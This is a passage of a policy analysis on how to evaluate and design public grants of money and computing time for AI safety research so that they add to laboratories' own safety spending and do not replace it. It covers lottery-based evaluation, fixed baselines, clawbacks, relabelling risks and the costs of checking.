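In *The impact of R&D policies*, Fornaro (2026) reviews about 20 years of studies and concludes that public support generally leads firms to spend more on R&D, but that its effects on innovation and productivity are less certain. Fornaro warns that journals may favour positive results. Business Finland, which gives firms such support, funded the review. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, about 40–45% of published estimates show that public support either adds no R&D or displaces private money.

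Two reviews that correct for publication bias find small average effects. *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, which covers 52 studies, finds that subsidies do not displace private spending but do not substantially increase it either. *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* estimates that a dollar of public support leads to 7.5 cents of additional private R&D.

The 7.5 cents come on top of the public dollar, so total R&D rises by about $1.08 and firms, on average, do not cut their own spending. But this does not show that the funded projects needed grants, because a firm could spend its grant on a project it had already planned and use the money it saved on another. A rise in total R&D is enough for an authority that wants more research of any kind, but not for one that wants safety tests.

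### What AIRR should record

Evaluators of AIRR could measure directly what most of these studies had to infer, by following the proposed projects themselves. The UK government expected unsuccessful cloud applicants, as well as successful ones, to take part in surveys and interviews with outside evaluators. For each project, the evaluators should record whether it went ahead, on what scale, when, and who paid. An example with 40 losers shows how much each fact can change the answer:

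| What evaluators record | What they find | Share that happened without the award |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the project went ahead | 20 of the 40 did | 50% of projects |
| On what scale | Those 20 ran at half the proposed size | 25% of the proposed work |
| When | Ten of the 20 started within a year | 25% of projects after one year, 50% after two |
| Who paid | Another public body paid for eight of the 20 | 30% of projects without public money |

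If the authority had funded the eight projects in the last row itself, its awards would have added nothing, but taxpayers would have paid either way. The evaluators should settle the definitions before the ballot so that they can't choose between 25% and 50% after seeing which makes the programme look better.

Losers have less reason than winners to answer a survey, and the cloud call lets any applicant withdraw from the evaluation. Suppose 24 of the 40 losers reply, and 16 of those 24 have gone ahead with their projects. That is 67% of those who replied, but the true share of all losers could be from 40% to 80%, depending on how many of the 16 companies that didn't reply also went ahead. Evaluators could narrow the range with published papers, company accounts and, with permission, cloud suppliers' records.

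Companies that hope to apply again may also understate what they managed without help. The evaluators plan to anonymise and combine answers before sharing them with the government, unless a company agrees otherwise. This should make companies more candid, but asking for even one invoice would be a better check.

The first projects under both calls were expected to begin in August 2026 at the earliest. Evaluators therefore cannot compare funded and rejected applicants one year after the projects start until late summer 2027.

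### How much 20 winners can show

The smallest difference that a standard test will reliably detect is approximately

*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the share of projects that go ahead without an award, *n*₁ the number of winners and *n*₂ the number of losers. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. With 20 winners, 40 losers and half the projects going ahead unaided,

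*d* = 2.8 × √[0.25 × (1/20 + 1/40)] = 0.38

or 38 percentage points. If the award raised the share of projects that go ahead from 50% to 70%, the test would miss the effect about two times in three. A result that is "not statistically significant" would then be poor evidence that the award did nothing.

The test is more likely to detect an effect on whether projects go ahead, because nearly every winner can be expected to use free computing time. In the earlier example, 95% of winners and 50% of losers went ahead, a difference of 45 percentage points, which is large enough to detect. But the authority presumably never doubted that free computing time has some effect. It wants to know how much of its spending is deadweight, and the ballot can estimate that only roughly. The margin of error is about 18 points either way, so the additional share could be anywhere from 27% to 63%, and each additional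 pound of work would cost the public between £1.59 and £3.70.

Pooling several rounds narrows the range:

| Rounds pooled | Winners | Losers | Smallest difference reliably detected | Margin of error around 45 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 38 points | ±18 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 27 points | ±13 |
| 4 | 80 | 160 | 19 points | ±9 |
| 10 | 200 | 400 | 12 points | ±6 |

Quadrupling the data halves the error. Following more losers from the same round helps less, because there are still only 20 winners. Even with an unlimited number of losers, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 31 points or more.

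Howell got clear results by pooling energy competitions over almost two decades and comparing firms only with rivals in the same competition. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, far too few to learn anything from a single competition.

AI funders may not want to wait that long, and the effect they are measuring may change in the meantime. An award made during a chip shortage probably adds more than one made after prices have fallen, so a pooled estimate of the two might not be accurate for either. AIRR could build a sample faster by asking the same questions in all its calls, and other countries' computing programmes could ask them too. The UK could then compare start-ups with start-ups across programmes, instead of relying on one ballot of 20.

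### Awards with nothing to compare them with

Pooling cannot show what one large award did for one of a handful of frontier developers. Suppose an authority gave a large grant for safety tests to one of five developers, chosen at random, and that developer then raised its safety spending more than any of the others. This would happen one time in five even if the grant had no effect. Researchers usually want the risk of a false alarm to be no more than one in 20, so a ranking of five developers could never meet their standard.

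An authority could ask the developer for monthly records of the compute it used for safety research before and after the award. A jump in the month the grant began would suggest that the grant made a difference, but developers also change their safety work when they release a new model or when a law takes effect. Other developers are a poor guide to what the grant recipient would have done without the money, because each has its own release dates and customers.

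Comparing winners with losers also goes wrong when an award to one company affects another. Suppose 60 companies want to run safety tests, but there is only enough commercial computing for 24 of them. An authority gives public computing time to 20 of the 60, chosen by lot. Eight of the winners would otherwise have used commercial computing, so eight more losers can now use it. In total, 44 companies run their tests instead of 24, so the awards have made 20 more tests possible. But all the winners and 24 of the 40 losers (60%) run their tests. Evaluators who compare the two groups will find a difference of 40 percentage points and conclude that the 20 awards led to only eight additional tests.

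Comparing winners with losers can also overstate a grant's effect if winners hire engineers whom the losers needed. The comparison also misses effects on companies that never applied. For example, Santoleri and colleagues found that the European grants encouraged new firms to start up in the winners' regions and industries.

An authority could detect such effects by making many awards in some regions or research fields and few in others, then checking whether unsuccessful applicants do better where more of their rivals won. This could work for local effects such as hiring, but it would probably miss the effect of freed computing capacity, since a cloud company can sell the hours to a customer anywhere.

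### Forecasts recorded before the award

For a single large award, an authority can at least record what well-informed people expected before it decided. It could ask several outside experts to forecast how much computing the developer would use for safety over the next year, first with the grant and then without it. If the developer gets the grant, only the first forecast can be compared with events. If that forecast is badly wrong, the authority has reason to distrust the second as well. An accurate forecast would make the second somewhat more credible, but an expert may know what a grant agreement requires and still have little idea what the company would have done without it.

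Forecasts are much more useful alongside a lottery. Before the ballot, assessors could write down the chance that each of the 60 companies would go ahead without an award, and the 40 losers would then put those forecasts to the test:

| Assessors' forecast | Losers | Went ahead | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% |

In this example, the assessors could hardly tell the two groups apart, so an authority that had used their judgment to choose applicants would have gained very little. The authority could correct the assessors' forecasts in the same way as applicants' own answers, by reading 20% as about 45%. The correction applies to the winners too, because a lottery picked them. Assessors also have less reason than applicants to slant their forecasts.

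Accurate forecasts would also make a small ballot more informative, because evaluators could adjust for chance differences between winners and losers. If the forecasts explained 30% of the variation in which projects go ahead, the smallest difference evaluators could reliably detect from one round would fall from 38 percentage points to about 32.

If an authority uses the forecasts to choose winners, it can no longer test all of them. It would fund companies with a 20% forecast chance of going ahead without a grant and refuse those with a 70% chance, so it would never learn how many of the companies it funded would have gone ahead anyway. It could keep learning by setting aside a few awards in each round for a lottery among all qualified applicants, whatever their forecasts.

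## How can a grant be kept from replacing money a laboratory already spends?

An authority can make a laboratory promise to keep spending a set amount of its own money on safety, and take back part of the grant if it spends less. The amount should match what the laboratory would have spent this year without the grant, which is hard to estimate. Last year's spending is easy to look up, but it would be much too low for a company that doubles in size every year. The authority and the laboratory also have to agree on what counts as safety work.

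### Why every receipt can be genuine

Suppose a laboratory uses 100,000 GPU hours a month of its own computing on safety research, and would continue to do so without a grant. An authority gives it another 40,000 hours a month on a public supercomputer to test its models for sabotage. The laboratory runs the tests, cuts its own safety computing to 65,000 hours, and uses the other 35,000 to train its next product. An auditor of the project will find that the named researchers spent all 40,000 hours on sabotage tests, as promised. But total safety computing has risen by only 5,000 hours a month, so the public has supplied eight hours for each hour of additional safety computing.

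Examining the project more closely would not show whether the grant replaced existing spending, because the change happened elsewhere in the laboratory. This can happen without dishonesty. A manager who allocates computing time each quarter may notice that the sabotage team now has plenty and give the next hours to a team that has none.

### How American schools dealt with the same problem

Title I, a US federal programme that gives extra money to schools with many poor pupils, has two rules to stop school districts from cutting their own contributions. The first, maintenance of effort, requires a district to spend at least 90% as much state and local money as it did the year before, in total or per pupil. A district that falls short for a second time within six years loses federal money in proportion to the shortfall. The second, "supplement, not supplant", requires that federal money add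 to state and local money, not replace it.

Until 2015, officials usually applied the second rule cost by cost. They presumed a district had broken the rule if it spent federal money on something the law already required, something the district had paid for itself the year before, or something it was buying for other pupils with its own money. Districts therefore had to keep records to justify each cost, and they had a reason to buy extras that were obviously new, such as separate reading lessons outside the classroom, even where better ordinary teaching would have done more good. A district could also pass the test on every item while giving its poorest schools less of its own money than it gave the others.

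Congress replaced this test in the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015. A district now has to show that its method of dividing state and local money gives each school as much as it would get without federal aid. Officials may no longer require the district to prove that individual costs are supplementary.

A cost-by-cost test would work badly for AI grants too. The laboratory with the sabotage tests would pass if those tests were new, and other applicants would learn to propose tests that looked new instead of repeating useful old ones. The 2015 test is better because it examines how the recipient allocates its own money. A laboratory could meet a version of it by showing that it sets its safety teams' computing budgets under a written rule that ignores outside grants. But officials can compare how a district treats schools with and without federal aid, while a laboratory may have only one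 safety programme. It could then adopt a rule that gives that programme little computing without treating it worse than any other.

### Paying only for increases

Another approach is to subsidise only the spending above a baseline. The United States does this with a tax credit for research. Under the simpler of its two versions, a company that did research in each of the previous three years gets 14% of its spending above half the average for those years:

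credit = 0.14 × [*Q*ₜ − 0.5 × (*Q*ₜ₋₁ + *Q*ₜ₋₂ + *Q*ₜ₋₃) / 3]

*Q*ₜ is this year's qualifying research spending, and the other three terms are the spending in each of the previous three years. If the result is negative, there is no credit.

A company that spends $10m every year gets 14% of $5m, or $700,000 a year, without having increased anything. If it spends an extra $1m this year, it earns another $140,000. But the extra spending also raises its baseline for the next three years, which costs it about $23,300 of credit in each. Over the four years it keeps only $70,000. Other baselines would change both figures:

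| Baseline, as a share of the past average | Credit on an extra $1m | Credit lost over the next three years | Net reward | Yearly credit for an unchanged $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140,000 | $0 | $140,000 | $1.4m |
| Half | $140,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 | $700,000 |
| All | $140,000 | $140,000 | $0 | $0 |

A higher baseline saves public money on existing research but weakens the reward for new research in the same proportion. For a company with steady spending, the American credit therefore works much like a plain 7% credit on everything it spends. (The reward is slightly better than that because the credit arrives before the losses. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, the reward is worth about 8.2%.)

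The original US research tax credit, introduced in 1981, set a company's baseline at its average research spending over the previous three years. Extra research raised the baseline for later years, so the company gained little from it except an earlier payment. In 1989 Congress switched to a baseline that did not rise with a company's later research spending.

An authority that wants to subsidise increases in safety research should measure them against a fixed baseline of past spending. A laboratory would then earn the full subsidy on each pound it spends above the baseline and nothing on the rest. The baseline period should end before the authority announces the scheme, or laboratories could hold back their safety spending to lower the baseline. Rules that require a laboratory to maintain its own spending should also use a fixed baseline, because if this year's spending becomes next year's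 minimum, a cautious finance director has a reason not to increase it.

### What counts as safety spending

A baseline needs a clear definition of what it measures. In September 2026 Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of how it divides its computing, including the estimate, mentioned earlier, that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that the safety category includes alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that safety's share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself, and that Anthropic counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally.

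Even with a published definition, the figures are easy to misread. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes them as 6 to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" and as money for safety monitoring, which is a narrower activity. At Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, 6% of all its computing would be about $540m, or $180m more than 6% of its research computing. A grant agreement requiring a laboratory to keep "6% of its computing" for safety could lead to a dispute of that size.

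Counting staff instead would have the same problem. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched public sources and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said this was too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. If so, its safety headcount depends largely on how it describes people's jobs.

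A laboratory can hide a cut in its safety spending by relabelling work that makes a model both safer and more useful. Suppose it spends £7m a year purely on safety and £3m on making its model follow instructions better, which serves both purposes. It reports a baseline of £7m. After it wins a grant, it moves £3m of the pure safety money to a product and starts counting the £3m of mixed work as safety. It still reports £7m, and if the grant's rules let the laboratory define safety spending, it has not broken them.

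*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to withstand companies that reframe their work. Because the definition is intended to limit capability research, it counts doubtful work as capability research. The same presumption suits a safety grant, because the recipient gains by calling its work safety research. The authority must also apply the presumption to the baseline, so that mixed work classed as capability research before the award is still classed that way afterwards.

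The same people should therefore classify both years, and they should not work for the laboratory. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company and give them access to its internal systems, so that they can monitor measures like these. An authority could use such evaluators' figures instead of the recipient's. It would still have to check who pays them, since carbon-credit auditors were also outsiders but worked for the developers they audited.

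### Office costs that became research

Chinese firms provide some evidence of how much relabelling a subsidy can cause. China taxes profits at a lower rate for firms that qualify as high-tech, and one requirement is spending a minimum share of sales on research. In an interview with Impactful Research (2021), the economist Daniel Yi Xu recalled seeing manufacturers' reported research spending cluster at 3%, 4% and 5% of sales, the thresholds for large, medium and small firms.

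Suppose a medium-sized firm has sales of ¥100m, makes a profit of ¥10m and spends ¥2.5m on real research. If it spent another ¥1.5m on research, it would qualify for a tax rate of 15% instead of 25%, saving it ¥1m a year. It can do the research, or it can move ¥1.5m of office expenses into its research accounts, which costs almost nothing unless the tax office notices.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records to separate real increases in research from relabelled spending. They estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2% of the research that firms reported, so only part of the reported increase was real. In a summary with the same title, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) say that firms relabelled administrative spending, among other things.

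The 24.2% is an estimate for manufacturers, not AI laboratories. Officials who oversee a few large grants can examine each recipient much more closely than a tax office can examine thousands of manufacturers. But an inspector can tell rent from research fairly easily, whereas a single training run is harder to classify because it can be both safety and capability work. A spending threshold also gives firms just below it the strongest incentive to misclassify spending, so an authority would do better to pay in proportion to spending than to make a whole grant depend on reaching the threshold.

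### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem, but there was no agreed way to measure whether it kept that promise.

Within a year OpenAI had disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received close to 20% and that senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra processors. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

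These anonymous accounts agree with Jan Leike, who had co-led the team and said publicly when he left that it had sometimes struggled for computing time. They are good evidence that the team had too little, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because the announcement had also said that many other teams would contribute.

OpenAI's promise then became broader. In 2024 five US senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The original commitment covered only computing power secured by July 2023, a limit the senators left out. OpenAI replied that it would uphold the promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Chief executive Sam Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced in Engadget's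 *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The 2023 announcement had treated the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI could count that work towards the 20% without doing any more of it.

The different readings are very far apart because OpenAI has grown so quickly. According to Quartz (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it spent about $30m on computing in 2017 and expected to spend $50bn in 2026. That is average growth of about 128% a year. Suppose, as a rough guide, that its computing capacity grew at the same rate from 100 units in the first year of the promise:

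| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 capacity each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 capacity each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of current capacity each year | 20 | 46 | 104 | 237 | 407 |

The most demanding reading requires about 20 times as much safety computing as the least demanding, which would take up only 0.4% of the company's capacity in the fourth year.

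OpenAI received no public money for this promise, so nobody had a contract to enforce. But if an authority had written the same sentence into a grant agreement as a baseline, it would have had great difficulty proving a breach unless the agreement also specified the unit, the year, which work counted, and who would count it.

### What usage records can prove

Granted computing time is usually well recorded. The software that schedules jobs on a public supercomputer records who ran each job, on how many processors and for how long. A cloud bill shows which account used the hours and what they cost. An authority can use these records to confirm that the right team used its award. It cannot rely on a job's name to tell what the job was for, since a researcher can call a product's training run "sabotage-test". It can, however, ask to see the code and results for a random sample of jobs.

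None of this covers the laboratory's own chips or its accounts with other cloud companies. For a thirty-person company with a single cloud account, the authority could ask for two years of bills. A frontier developer would have to keep much fuller records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes records of this kind, in which a company logs every GPU hour it uses, with the type of work and details such as the user and the model, and then publishes the totals.

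Dean and Larsen designed this method to verify a slowdown in capability research. They think companies with a strong reason to cheat could get around basic logging, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough for their example, in which capability research falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, but it may not be for a safety grant. Anthropic's safety work took up 6% of its research computing, or about 4% of all its computing. If the error is also a share of all computing, it would be larger than the amount Anthropic used for safety work.

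Outside estimates can provide a rough check on the total computing a company logs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research group estimates how much computing the largest developers use, including what they rent. Such an estimate might show that a company had left a large data centre out of its logs, but it could not show that a manager had moved 35,000 hours from one team to another.

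Even complete and honest logs would not show why a laboratory changed its spending. In the sabotage example, they would show its own safety computing falling from 100,000 hours a month to 65,000, but the laboratory might attribute the drop to the end of another project. The records of its quarterly allocation meetings would be more useful. If a manager wrote that the safety team needed fewer hours because it now had public ones, that would be direct evidence of displacement. But managers would probably stop writing such things down if they knew an auditor would read the minutes.

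### Taking the money back

A clawback is a term that makes a recipient repay part of a grant if stated conditions are met. The clawback in the UK's streamlined route covers only subsidies used for another purpose, so it would not apply to the laboratory with the sabotage tests. To deter displacement, the agreement must also require repayment when the laboratory's own safety spending falls below the baseline.

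The repayment should grow with the shortfall. Suppose the baseline is £7m, the grant is £10m, and the laboratory spends only £4m of its own money on safety, a shortfall of £3m. If it must repay £1 for every £1 of shortfall, it owes £3m and gains nothing by moving the money. If it had to repay the whole £10m for any shortfall, an authority would be reluctant to enforce the term against a laboratory that missed the baseline by £50,000, and a laboratory that expected to miss it would have no reason to reduce the shortfall.

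Recovering £1 for each £1 of shortfall in a laboratory's own spending removes the gain only if the authority detects every shortfall. If it detects half of them, it has to recover £2 for each £1. It can't raise the multiple indefinitely, because English courts won't enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. An authority that spends more on detection can therefore set a lower multiple.

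Recovering money is harder than withholding it. A start-up may have already spent its whole grant, while a frontier developer has the money to repay but also to dispute for years what counts as safety. AISI already pays its Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears. An authority that did the same could withhold the last few payments until evaluators had checked the laboratory's safety spending for the year. A grant of computing time may involve no payments to withhold, and the laboratory cannot return hours it has used. The agreement could set a price for those hours in advance, or let the laboratory repay them by giving other researchers time on its own machines.

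The authority also has to decide whether to set the baseline in pounds or in hours of computing. If the price of computing falls by 30%, a laboratory doing the same research would spend 30% less on computing and miss a baseline in pounds. If it buys faster chips, it may miss a baseline in hours while doing more research. The agreement should specify how to adjust the baseline for both changes.

Growth is a bigger problem than either. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding their computing faster than the world as a whole. Suppose a laboratory spent £7m on safety last year. Everything it does is growing at OpenAI's average rate, so without a grant it would spend £16m this year. It receives £10m for safety work and moves as much of its own money elsewhere as the rules allow:

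| Minimum own spending on safety | Amount | Own money it can move | Additional part of the grant | Public cost of each additional pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of last year's | £6.3m | £9.7m | £0.3m | £33.33 |
| Last year's | £7m | £9m | £1m | £10.00 |
| Twice last year's | £14m | £2m | £8m | £1.25 |
| Same share of all spending as last year | £16m | £0 | £10m | £1.00 |

If the baseline is last year's spending, the laboratory could use 90% of the grant to replace its own spending and never owe anything. A tax credit for increases in research spending has the same weakness. Under the American formula, a company growing at this rate would earn credit on about 88% of its research spending, even if the credit did not change its behavior.

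A fixed share works best here because the required amount grows with the company, but it assumes that safety spending would have grown at the same rate. If the laboratory had planned to let the share fall, the rule requires it to spend more of its own money than it otherwise would. An authority might welcome that, though the laboratory could turn down the grant. A laboratory that had planned to raise the share could still use the grant to cover the planned increase and spend its own money elsewhere. The requirement to double spending can be too strict, because a laboratory whose growth had stalled would have to find £7m that it never intended to spend.

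It is also safer to set the required safety share as a percentage of all the laboratory's computing than of its research computing alone. A laboratory could meet a requirement based on research computing by reclassifying some capability research as product development. The authority can check total computing against cloud bills, chip purchases and outside estimates, so it would only have to argue with the laboratory about how much counts as safety work.

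## When is checking worth its cost?

Checking whether an applicant needs a grant is worthwhile when the award is large and the authority is unsure of the answer. An official should spend an hour or two checking a university group's request for £30,000 of computing time, but only a thorough and expensive check can justify a £10m award to a frontier developer.

### What an imperfect check buys

Suppose 30% of applicants need a grant to do their project, and assessors pass 90% of those applicants and 60% of the rest. Out of 100 applicants, they pass 27 who need the grant and 42 who don't. So 27 of the 69 projects they pass, or 39%, would not happen without a grant, compared with 30% if they picked projects at random.

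Passing the check multiplies the odds that an applicant needs the grant by 90/60, or 1.5. How much this helps depends on the starting odds and on how well assessors can tell the two groups apart:

| Applicants that need the grant | Pass rate among them | Pass rate among the rest | Additional share of projects passed | Cost of each additional pound, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
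| 5% | 90% | 60% | 7% | £20.00, £13.67 |
| 30% | 90% | 60% | 39% | £3.33, £2.56 |
| 30% | 90% | 30% | 56% | £3.33, £1.78 |
| 30% | 90% | 80% | 33% | £3.33, £3.07 |
| 30% | 70% | 80% | 27% | £3.33, £3.67 |
| 80% | 90% | 60% | 86% | £1.25, £1.17 |

If an authority has more good applicants than awards, it can give a refused applicant's money to another. Let *G* be the size of the grant, *b* the share of applicants that need it, and *s* and *f* the pass rates for those that do and those that don't. Checking one applicant then adds, on average,

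*G* × *b*(1 − *b*) × (*s* − *f*)

pounds of additional work. For a £400,000 award and the first set of pass rates, this is £400,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3, or £25,200. To fill 20 such awards, assessors would have to check about 29 applicants, and the additional work would rise from £2.4m to £3.13m, a gain of about £730,000.

The gain from checking is largest when half the applicants need the grant. It shrinks towards zero as the authority becomes surer that applicants do, or do not, need it. The formula accounts for assessors wrongly refusing applicants who need the grant, but it assumes all projects are equally valuable.

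### What checks cost

Staff time is probably the smallest cost. In a 2021 impact assessment of its subsidy law, the UK government assumed that two officials would each need about a day to assess a subsidy or scheme against the legal principles. It estimated that this and the other paperwork would cost £740, with a range of £230 to £1,850. Its figures for in-depth assessments of the riskiest subsidies work out at roughly £10,000 each.

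Officials have since found the assessment harder than that suggests. In Revealing Reality's *Public Authorities’ Experiences of the Subsidy Control Regime*, a study for the CMA based on 50 interviews, 27 of 52 respondents called the assessment difficult and 29 had used outside advisers. Few had changed the subsidy as a result, often because they had already chosen the recipient. One official called it "a compliance exercise, not a policy design exercise". Middleton, Lopes and colleagues, in *The Subsidy Control Act, three years on*, reach the same conclusion from the CMA's own review. If the authority has already decided before it checks, every applicant passes, so *s* equals *f* and the gain is zero.

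The UK's subsidy control rules can stop a subsidy before anyone assesses it. According to the law firm TLT's *UK Subsidy Control*, the Competition and Markets Authority found that some authorities had dropped proposed subsidies because of the requirements. Nobody knows whether those subsidies would have changed what the recipients did.

*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt et al., 2026) estimates that each application to four UK research schemes cost £24,445 to prepare and judge, and that applicants bore 89% of this. The cost was 3% of the money requested but 13% of the money awarded, because most applications failed. Only 11% of the people surveyed replied, so the figures are rough.

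An authority can avoid much of this cost by asking for evidence late in the selection process. If 300 companies compete for 20 awards and each spends £1,000 on extra documents, the total is £300,000. If only the 29 companies in line for an award have to supply them, the total is £29,000.

Delay can cost more than either. If results lose 30% of their usefulness in a year and the discount rate is 3%, as assumed earlier, a month's wait reduces a project's value by about 3.2%. For 20 awards of £400,000, that is about £250,000, and three months would wipe out the £730,000 gain. This assumes that projects wait for the decision, as the rule against starting early encourages them to do. The EU system, which the UK has left, took at least six to nine months to approve a subsidy outside the general exemption. Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reports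 that UKRI plans to speed up its decisions, with a target of 90 days for bids on topics that applicants choose. Another month of checks would add a third to that time.

### Objections to testing, and replies

A test can favour the applicants it should exclude. A rich company can hire a consultant to write a moving account of its need, while a poor one has to write its own. In the fifth row of the table, 80% of the applicants that don't need the grant pass, but only 70% of those that do, so the authority would do better to choose applicants at random. Universities have the same problem with unequal help. Vorley, Roper and Nelles (2026), in *Invisible Obligations*, found that the hidden costs of supporting applications had led some universities to cut back their help for applicants. The remedy is to ask for records that applicants already have, such as cloud bills, and let officials do the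 analysis, because a consultant can improve an invoice much less than an essay.

Another objection is that testing for additionality favours projects nobody else wanted, perhaps for good reason. A grant for a hopeless project is wholly additional, because nobody else would fund it. The objection is fair if an authority ranks applicants by additionality alone, but the authority can instead multiply each project's value by the chance that it needs the grant. A project worth £3m with a 30% chance of needing the grant scores £0.9m, and ranks above a project worth £0.5m that certainly needs it. Assessors should also find out why other funders said no. An investor who turns down a commercial product probably doubts that it will sell, but one who turns down safety research that any rival could copy may still think the research is excellent.

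The objection that checking is unfair to responsible laboratories is harder to answer. Suppose one laboratory already spends £7m a year on safety tests and another spends nothing. Both ask for £10m to run the same £10m programme. The grant would add £3m of tests at the first laboratory and £10m at the second, so checking for additionality rewards the laboratory that neglected safety. Others may then cut their safety budgets to qualify.

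An authority can reduce this problem by asking about the next project instead of the whole programme. The first laboratory has already paid for the tests it values most, and may be no more willing than the second to pay for another. Using a baseline from before the scheme also removes the reward for later cuts. The largest developers have little reason to make such cuts anyway. On the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic spends about $360m on safety computing in half a year, and it would be unlikely to cut that to improve its chances of a £10m grant. A start-up or a university department could more easily hold back £100,000.

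A project with large public benefits may deserve support even if it would probably happen anyway. If a £400,000 grant has a 30% chance of bringing about a test worth £3m to the public, the expected benefit is £900,000, more than twice the cost. When an authority has enough money for every good applicant, a check can do harm. At the original pass rates, assessors would refuse 31 of 100 such applicants, saving £12.4m. Three of those 31 needed the grant, so the public would lose £9m of benefits.

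Of the saving to taxpayers, £11.2m is money that would only have moved from them to companies. If raising each pound of tax costs society an extra 25p, society saves £2.8m on those 28 grants and £1.5m on the other three. The total of £4.3m is less than half of what it loses. The argument against checking is much weaker when money is short, because the authority then has to choose between projects, and of two equally valuable tests it should fund the one less likely to happen without a grant.

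### Small awards and academic applicants

British rules require less scrutiny of small subsidies. A company can receive up to £315,000 over three financial years without any assessment against the subsidy control principles. Above that, the UK government tells authorities to match the rigour of their analysis to the subsidy's size and its potential to distort competition. In August 2025, the threshold for compulsory independent review rose from £10m to £25m in most sectors, according to the UK government's *UK subsidy control statutory guidance* (2025). A review can take 30 working days, or six weeks, which was the deadline in the CMA's *Referral of the proposed Mayoral Revolving Growth Subsidy Scheme* (2026).

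It is reasonable to check small awards lightly, because an authority could skip the smaller half of all awards and still examine nearly all the spending. The CMA's *Appendix G* counts 33,950 subsidies worth £156.6bn between January 2023 and the end of 2025, half of them for £234,023 or less. That half can therefore total at most about £4bn, or 2.5% of the money. The share is still under 4% if we exclude the Sizewell C nuclear power scheme, which accounts for £50.3bn.

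Checking every application would also be expensive. The National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation providing support through grants* (2025) reports that UKRI assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants in 2023–24. Checking them all would have cost £21m at £740 each, or £289m at £10,000 each, the latter being nearly 5% of the £6bn UKRI spent on grants.

But £4bn is a lot of money, and some programmes consist entirely of small awards. A rule exempting awards below £500,000 would exempt every award in the UK's cloud call. The government also knows least about small subsidies, because authorities don't have to record most awards below £100,000. The CMA could not tell how much goes unrecorded.

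Exemptions also give people a reason to stay under the limit. The UK government warned in 2021 of "creative compliance", such as splitting a programme into smaller projects. A minority of the officials who spoke to Revealing Reality had cut an award below £315,000 to avoid the assessment. The CMA looked for unusual numbers of awards just under the limit and found too little evidence to conclude that authorities do this often.

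A larger fault is that the size of an award is a poor guide to whether the recipient needs it. The law firm CMS's *Draft of a revised General Block Exemption Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU's draft rules offer simpler conditions for small amounts of aid "regardless of company size". A small award to a huge company is among the least likely to change what the recipient does. Such thresholds make more sense for protecting competition, which small awards seldom harm, than for avoiding grants for work that would happen anyway. An exemption for AI grants should therefore depend on the applicant's size as well as the award's.

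The case for exempting academics is that most of them need the money, so *b*(1 − *b*) is small, and that they have little time for more forms. UKRI typically pays 80% of a research project's cost and the university finds the rest, so a group that could get full funding elsewhere has some reason to try there first. This is slight further evidence that those who apply to UKRI need the money. The case against is that another funder would often have paid, and that a company could submit its project through a university partner. Academics should not have to provide financial forecasts, but they should still have to list their other bids and any company that will use the results.

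Authorities can also exempt small awards from individual checks and examine them as a group. Suppose a programme makes 1,000 awards of £30,000. Following up 100 refused applicants at £500 each would cost £50,000, less than 0.2% of the budget. If the programme had chosen winners by lottery, the follow-up would show what share of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, to within about ten percentage points. Few small programmes get such a study by default. According to the National Audit Office, UKRI systematically commissions evaluations only above £20m, or where a grant is especially novel or contentious.

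Publishing awards is cheaper still. BEIS's *Subsidy Control Bill 2021* estimates that recording subsidies as small as £100,000 would cost £1.6m over ten years. The bill's first version would have let authorities leave much larger subsidies unrecorded, and *Transparency in the Subsidy Control Bill*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, warned that £4bn of subsidies could go unseen. A public record doesn't establish what a company would have done without the subsidy, but it lets other funders notice that they are paying for the same project.

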